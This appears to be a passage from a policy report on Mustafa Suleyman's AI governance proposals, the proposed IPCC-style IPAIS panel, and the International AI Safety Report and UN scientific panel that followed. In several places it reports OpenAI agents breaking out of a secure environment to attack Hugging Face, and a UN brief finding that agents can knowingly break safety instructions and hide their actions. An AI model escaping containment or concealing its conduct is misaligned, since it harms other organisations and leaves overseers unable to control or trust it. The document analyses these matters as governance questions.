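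Only parts of the election ban exist in law. South Korea forbids campaigning with deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and some American states restrict deceptive deepfakes or require labels. The AI Act classes systems designed to influence votes as high-risk but allows them under certain conditions. None of these laws would stop a chatbot from comparing two candidates.

The US federal government has moved towards evaluating AI models, but in private. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for assessing frontier AI but would not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of what Suleyman wanted is in it. The announcement came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure internal environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the incident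 exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' cybersecurity and in the American system for overseeing AI.

### Objections and replies

Critics of licensing argue that it protects established companies. A large firm can supply the lawyers, testers and time needed for a licence application more easily than a new one can. Suleyman conceded a related point to 80,000 Hours when discussing limits on open-source models. He said it was "not great" to hear the case from someone who had raised a lot of money and would benefit, and called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He still thought he was right, and hoped that people without a stake would make the same argument. Wiblin, who does not run an AI company, said he agreed.

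A rule can be sound even if its supporters stand to gain from it, but their interest is a reason to examine the details closely. A compute threshold exempts developers who could never afford thousands of chips, which answers much of the worry about small firms. It does less to protect a well-funded challenger, such as Inflection in 2023. The objection has become stronger since Suleyman moved to Microsoft, and it returned in 2026 when the leading laboratories began to discuss slowing down together. The notes to The Verge's September interview with him, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, link to an article about whether the slowdown was "a safety pact or a cartel".

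Open-source developers object that restrictions would cut off the cheap access that lets anyone experiment. Suleyman agreed that openness had been "the engine of progress" in the past. He said that Meta's Llama 2, then a leading open model, had not materially increased the risk of catastrophe and that he was glad people could use it. He was concerned about models several generations later, though he agreed with Wiblin that restrictions should start before those models arrived.

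Suleyman's answer on enforcement was weaker. Someone had compared limiting open models to stopping the rain by catching it in your hands, and he called this "a very good rebuttal". Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so legal limits would have to apply before publication, when regulators know least about how people will use it.

Wiblin also challenged Suleyman for seeking ways to slow AI down while building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Suleyman replied that the training run was not dangerous, because the main threat came from the spread of power. He said others would build such models anyway, and that taking part had won Inflection a place in the White House talks. He promised to step back when necessary from autonomy (a model setting its own goals and acting without oversight) and recursive self-improvement (a model rewriting and retraining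 itself).

The point about competitors fits his case for law, since restraint by one company achieves little if he is right about the incentives. The first reply is less convincing, because he had just explained that a frontier model's abilities appear within about three years in models small enough for many more people to run. Training a larger model therefore eventually adds to the spread of power, even if its maker never publishes it.

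### At Microsoft

In 2023 Suleyman said of Inflection, "we're not trying to build a superintelligence", and complained that the obsession with the subject had put off policymakers. By November 2025 he was setting out Microsoft's plans to build one. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) described AI that would far exceed human performance while remaining in the service of people. According to Shehadi (2025) in *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI*, he called the following month for limits to keep the technology under human control.

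His view of the timing has also changed. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no evidence of a coming runaway in AI capabilities that would require a slowdown. He put that danger about a decade away, a loose estimate he called "medium term", and gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some existential threat within that period. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he told the BBC in September 2026 that AI without proper management could become a "silicon species" competing with humans, and that he wanted tighter guardrails. The decade he gave runs until 2033, so events have not refuted his forecast. But he had named autonomy as a sign that the danger might arrive sooner, and within three years autonomous agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

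He remains wary of putting numbers on the risk of catastrophe. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at more than 10%, Suleyman told Herrera that this was "not really a helpful frame". His own 2023 estimate, a nontrivial percentage, was similar but vaguer.

He still defends regulation. That September he said people should not automatically regard it as a bad thing, according to Gao (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*. This is much milder than asking for licences, and his most detailed proposals that month were for the companies. Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. The code is self-governance, because Microsoft wrote it and can change it. It sets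 out a chain of command and constraints meant to keep humans in control.

Suleyman also asked the leading laboratories to tell "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. This resembles his scale audit, but it covers capability instead of size, and he did not say it should be a legal duty. Anthropic had just offered independent evaluators permanent access inside the company. Suleyman said that for such schemes to go ahead, the companies would still have to find a neutral evaluator, agree on what the work involved and when it would start, and settle the details with regulators. He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

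A month later Suleyman's colleague Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called more plainly for global AI safety rules and told the BBC that "your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). In November 2026 Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is not binding.

Suleyman told Axios on 30 November that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that developers should then "stop entirely", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). In 2023 he had promised to step back from particular capabilities when the time came. His newer position is broader because it covers any model its makers cannot reliably control. Under a licensing system, a regulator would decide whether a model met that standard, but without one the company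 that paid to build the model decides.

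## The proposed International Panel on AI Safety and what followed

In October 2023, about six weeks after *The Coming Wave* came out, Suleyman proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It would tell governments what AI systems could do, how dangerous they were and how fast they were improving, but it would have no power over AI companies. Nobody founded IPAIS, but two other bodies now do part of the work he proposed for it.

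### How the IPCC works

The scientists who assess climate research for the IPCC state how certain each finding is and where experts disagree. In one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. A full cycle of reports takes six or seven years.

Governments can influence the text of an IPCC report during review and again when they endorse the finished work. Experts comment on one draft, experts and governments on the next, and governments on a third, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). At endorsement, governments "accept" the full report, agreeing that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through its wording, but they "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, according to an IPCC fact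 sheet (2024). Delegates discuss the summary until they agree on it, and the authors attend to make sure that no change contradicts the full report.

In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week negotiating one of these IPCC summaries. Big emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened it, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*. But governments find it harder to dispute findings they have approved. *Governmental approval*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, quotes two former IPCC leaders who credit the approval sessions with creating "broadly shared ownership" of the science.

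### Earlier plans for an AI version

France and Canada proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018. The United States resisted at first, and the resulting Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020, had a looser task. Its expert groups ran projects and wrote reports on subjects such as responsible AI and the future of work, but governments never came to rely on it for an agreed account of the science. In 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

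Ho and colleagues returned to the idea in July 2023. They outlined four institutions, including a Commission on Frontier AI that would build expert agreement on the technology's risks and opportunities. Their group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now chairs one of the two existing bodies and co-chairs the other.

A month later, in August, Suleyman and Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, published *The AI Power Paradox* in *Foreign Affairs*. They wanted a scientific body like the IPCC to establish the facts, a form of arms control between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond when AI threatened to disrupt the world, much as central bankers and finance ministries respond to a financial crisis. By October Suleyman was proposing the scientific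 panel on its own.

### What IPAIS would do

Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) made the case for an international panel in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, published in the *Financial Times* on 19 October. Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), a list of design principles. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote it with Bremmer, Carnegie president Tino Cuéllar, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, the historian Philip Zelikow and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

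The panel would rely largely on information from AI companies, because they do much of the most advanced work. The companies would report to it voluntarily, before any law required them to. If a company refused full access, the panel would collect whatever information was public.

Computer scientists and other researchers would assess this material, without diplomats or political appointees in charge. They would regularly report which models existed, how they worked, what they could do, who was using them and where, and what to expect in three years. They would keep track of possible remedies, including policies, but would not make policy or regulate anyone. For example, if a company had trained a model that could find software flaws unaided, the panel might report how well it did this and how soon rivals would catch up, and governments would decide what to do about it.

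Unlike the IPCC, the proposed "IPCC for AI" would not need governments to approve its summaries line by line. Suleyman and Schmidt praised the IPCC as independent but did not mention this approval step. Without it, their panel would work faster and avoid the kind of bargaining seen in March 2023, but governments would also have less reason to feel bound by its findings.

The panel would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share details. Outsiders can look up the papers that the IPCC cites, but they could not check a finding based on a company's confidential test results and would have to trust the panel.

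The third difference is that IPAIS would help create new benchmarks, or standard tests, where agreed measures were missing. This is hard to reconcile with the promise in the *Financial Times* that it would stay out of primary research, because designing a test for dangerous capabilities is research. The choice of test also affects which company's model looks risky.

Suleyman and colleagues left the hardest parts of the plan for later: how to secure long-term funding, win broad international support, govern the organisation and keep it out of political fights. They wanted IPAIS to have stable funding and complete independence, but did not suggest who should pay.

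### A first step towards law, or a reason to wait

A month earlier Suleyman had been asking for licences, but now he and Schmidt called demands to "just regulate" simplistic. They wrote that governments had to deal with lawmakers' basic lack of understanding of AI before rushing into "over-regulating", which, taken on its own, is an argument for delay.

Elsewhere, the article implies that legal mechanisms would follow, since the two men expected companies to report to the panel "even before legal mechanisms come into play". A licensing authority would also need the panel's information on what models can do to decide which ones should require a licence. The two men wrote the article together, so its wording may have been a compromise.

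Suleyman and Schmidt called for study "first" but did not say what finding or date should end it and start the legislation, so a company that opposed a licensing bill could have quoted them and asked lawmakers to wait for the next report. Suleyman estimated that governments had until about March 2025 to act. The first full International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned two weeks after his article, came out in January 2025. Lawmakers who had waited for it would have had about two months left.

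Licensing and a scientific panel are compatible if governments work on both at once, and recent expert reports give good reasons not to make one wait for the other. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) uses the same phrase in its *Preliminary Report* and warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide.

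### Support and criticism

Demis Hassabis, Suleyman's co-founder at DeepMind, backed the general idea the same month. He told *The Guardian* that the world should begin with something like the IPCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He also wanted a safety research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and another body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

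The harshest attack came from Lewis's *AI hysteria is out of control*, in the online magazine *Spiked*. Lewis wrongly claimed that the panel was meant to regulate AI. He mainly argued that experts were themselves the source of the alarm, and that an official panel would give their fears the authority of science. He called the IPCC a "debate-ender" and expected an AI version to move decisions out of public view.

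Lewis had a point about the state of the field. Ho and colleagues noted that experts disagreed even on whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and a report that aims for consensus can make such a field look more settled than it is. But a panel can address this by reporting the disagreement, which is part of the UN panel's mandate. Lewis also thought AI was "a million miles away" from acting as an agent, but less than three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

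Other critics worried about the industry's influence. Shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 civil society groups and individuals complained in an open letter that big technology companies dominated the event and that it shut out the workers and communities AI would affect most. The letter was about the summit, but its objection also applies to IPAIS, because Suleyman and Amodei ran AI companies and Schmidt had run Google. Their panel would also have left everything except safety and security to other bodies, so discrimination and job losses would largely have fallen outside its work.

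Ho and colleagues had already raised two doubts about such a panel. There was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to summarise, so they suggested that it hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more. And if governments nominated the experts, as they do at the IPCC, there would be no established discipline like climate science to limit the influence of those governments' interests. Less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

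*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed dividing the work. The UN would slowly build agreement among governments, while a separate group of experts would report more often on extreme risks, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI site.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

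METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings:

2^3.3 ≈ 10

If an annual report describes models that can handle three-hour tasks, models will be handling 30-hour tasks by the time the next report appears. At that rate, task length would double 20 times in six years, growing about a millionfold. This calculation isn't a forecast, but it rules out using the IPCC's timetable for AI.

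In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used a slower estimate, a doubling every four to seven months, which still means three- to eightfold growth a year. That range was out of date within five months, at least on METR's tasks. Findings on subjects that change more slowly, such as how schools use AI, should last longer.

Both existing bodies publish shorter papers between their main reports. The International AI Safety Report issued its second "Key Update" in November 2025, about three months before its next full edition, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The UN panel writes quicker thematic briefs, which go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual report, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

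### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Government leaders and AI executives met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Every country represented, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. The countries also agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which Britain commissioned Bengio to lead (UK government, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks*, 2023).

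In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that the way countries had set up the IPCC inspired the idea, and he did not mention Suleyman's article. Sunak had first proposed the report the week after the article appeared, and Inflection was at the summit, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Suleyman may therefore have had some influence. But Hassabis and Bengio had also recommended such a body, and the French and Canadian governments had tried to create one five years earlier.

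The second edition, published in February 2026, resembles the IPAIS proposal in several ways. Bengio led more than 30 writers, who had full discretion over the text and made no policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise them. The edition focuses on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems and includes forecasts up to 2030, much as Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for predictions three years ahead. Cuéllar was an informal reviewer.

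The companies' role is smaller than Suleyman wanted. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft, but the writers summarise existing research and do not run a channel for confidential reports. The Bletchley summit left model inspection to national bodies. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute, and companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. The Carnegie proposal expected IPAIS to work alongside such institutes.

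Nor did the report solve the problem of international support. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN took longer to set up its panel, which Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces to a recommendation from the Secretary-General's high-level advisory body. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, without recommending policy, and may not deal with military uses.

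In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported. The United States and Paraguay voted against. According to the Inquirer, an American delegate said her country would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to how the UN had selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates.

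The first objection is weak because the panel has no authority over AI. It still matters because it came from the United States, which, by the panel's figures, has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they do not represent their government.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran. Richer countries strongly opposed this and largely got their way. Oweke thinks cutting scientists off from governments can make their findings irrelevant to policy. That risk is also the main weakness of the IPAIS design. Nearly all sides wanted the panel to be independent of the technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

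The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report lists 386 references, including a few duplicates, so the evidence base was still thin compared with that of climate science. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, but little evidence of how well any of them worked. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund were among the panel's funders. At the launch, the panel said its first comprehensive report was due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at a review in its 2027–28 session.

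Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, welcomed the report. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) contrasted the panel's broad membership with a recent G7 meeting of heads of government and technology executives. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the members had defined AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and feared that policies based on the report would also overlook those people's responsibility. The members did write that design and deployment decisions were the main causes of harm, which he called sensible but at odds with much of the rest of the report.

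On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in. The panel found that the AI system involved had the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to. It concluded that companies had neglected basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief came out within months of the incident, and no government had to approve its wording.

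### The design and the results compared

| | IPCC | IPAIS, as proposed | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Scientists, many nominated by governments | Computer scientists and other experts | More than 30 writers, led by Bengio | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Governments' control of the text | Line-by-line approval of summaries | None planned | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | None |
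| Main evidence | Published research | Company reports and public information | Existing research, with companies reviewing drafts | Existing research |
| New benchmarks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Scope | Climate change | AI safety and security | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | "Regularly" | Yearly, with updates | Yearly, with briefs |
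| Funding | Mainly member governments | Undecided | Britain provides much of the secretariat | Voluntary contributions, made public |

The two existing bodies have the independent scientists and regular reports that Suleyman asked for. But neither gives companies a trusted place to report details they keep from the public, which would have been IPAIS's most distinctive feature. Both therefore depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

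In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a different way of getting that information. Under his plan, described in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, the United States would oversee a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it, and most of its board would be independent. Companies would hand over their frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be released in the United States, wherever its developer was based.

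Such a body would know far more about unreleased models than the UN panel does, and it could eventually keep an unreleased model off the American market. Other governments would have much less say in it, although the rules would apply to their companies too. Hassabis wanted it running by the end of 2026. Amodei, who had backed IPAIS, has gone further, calling for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models.
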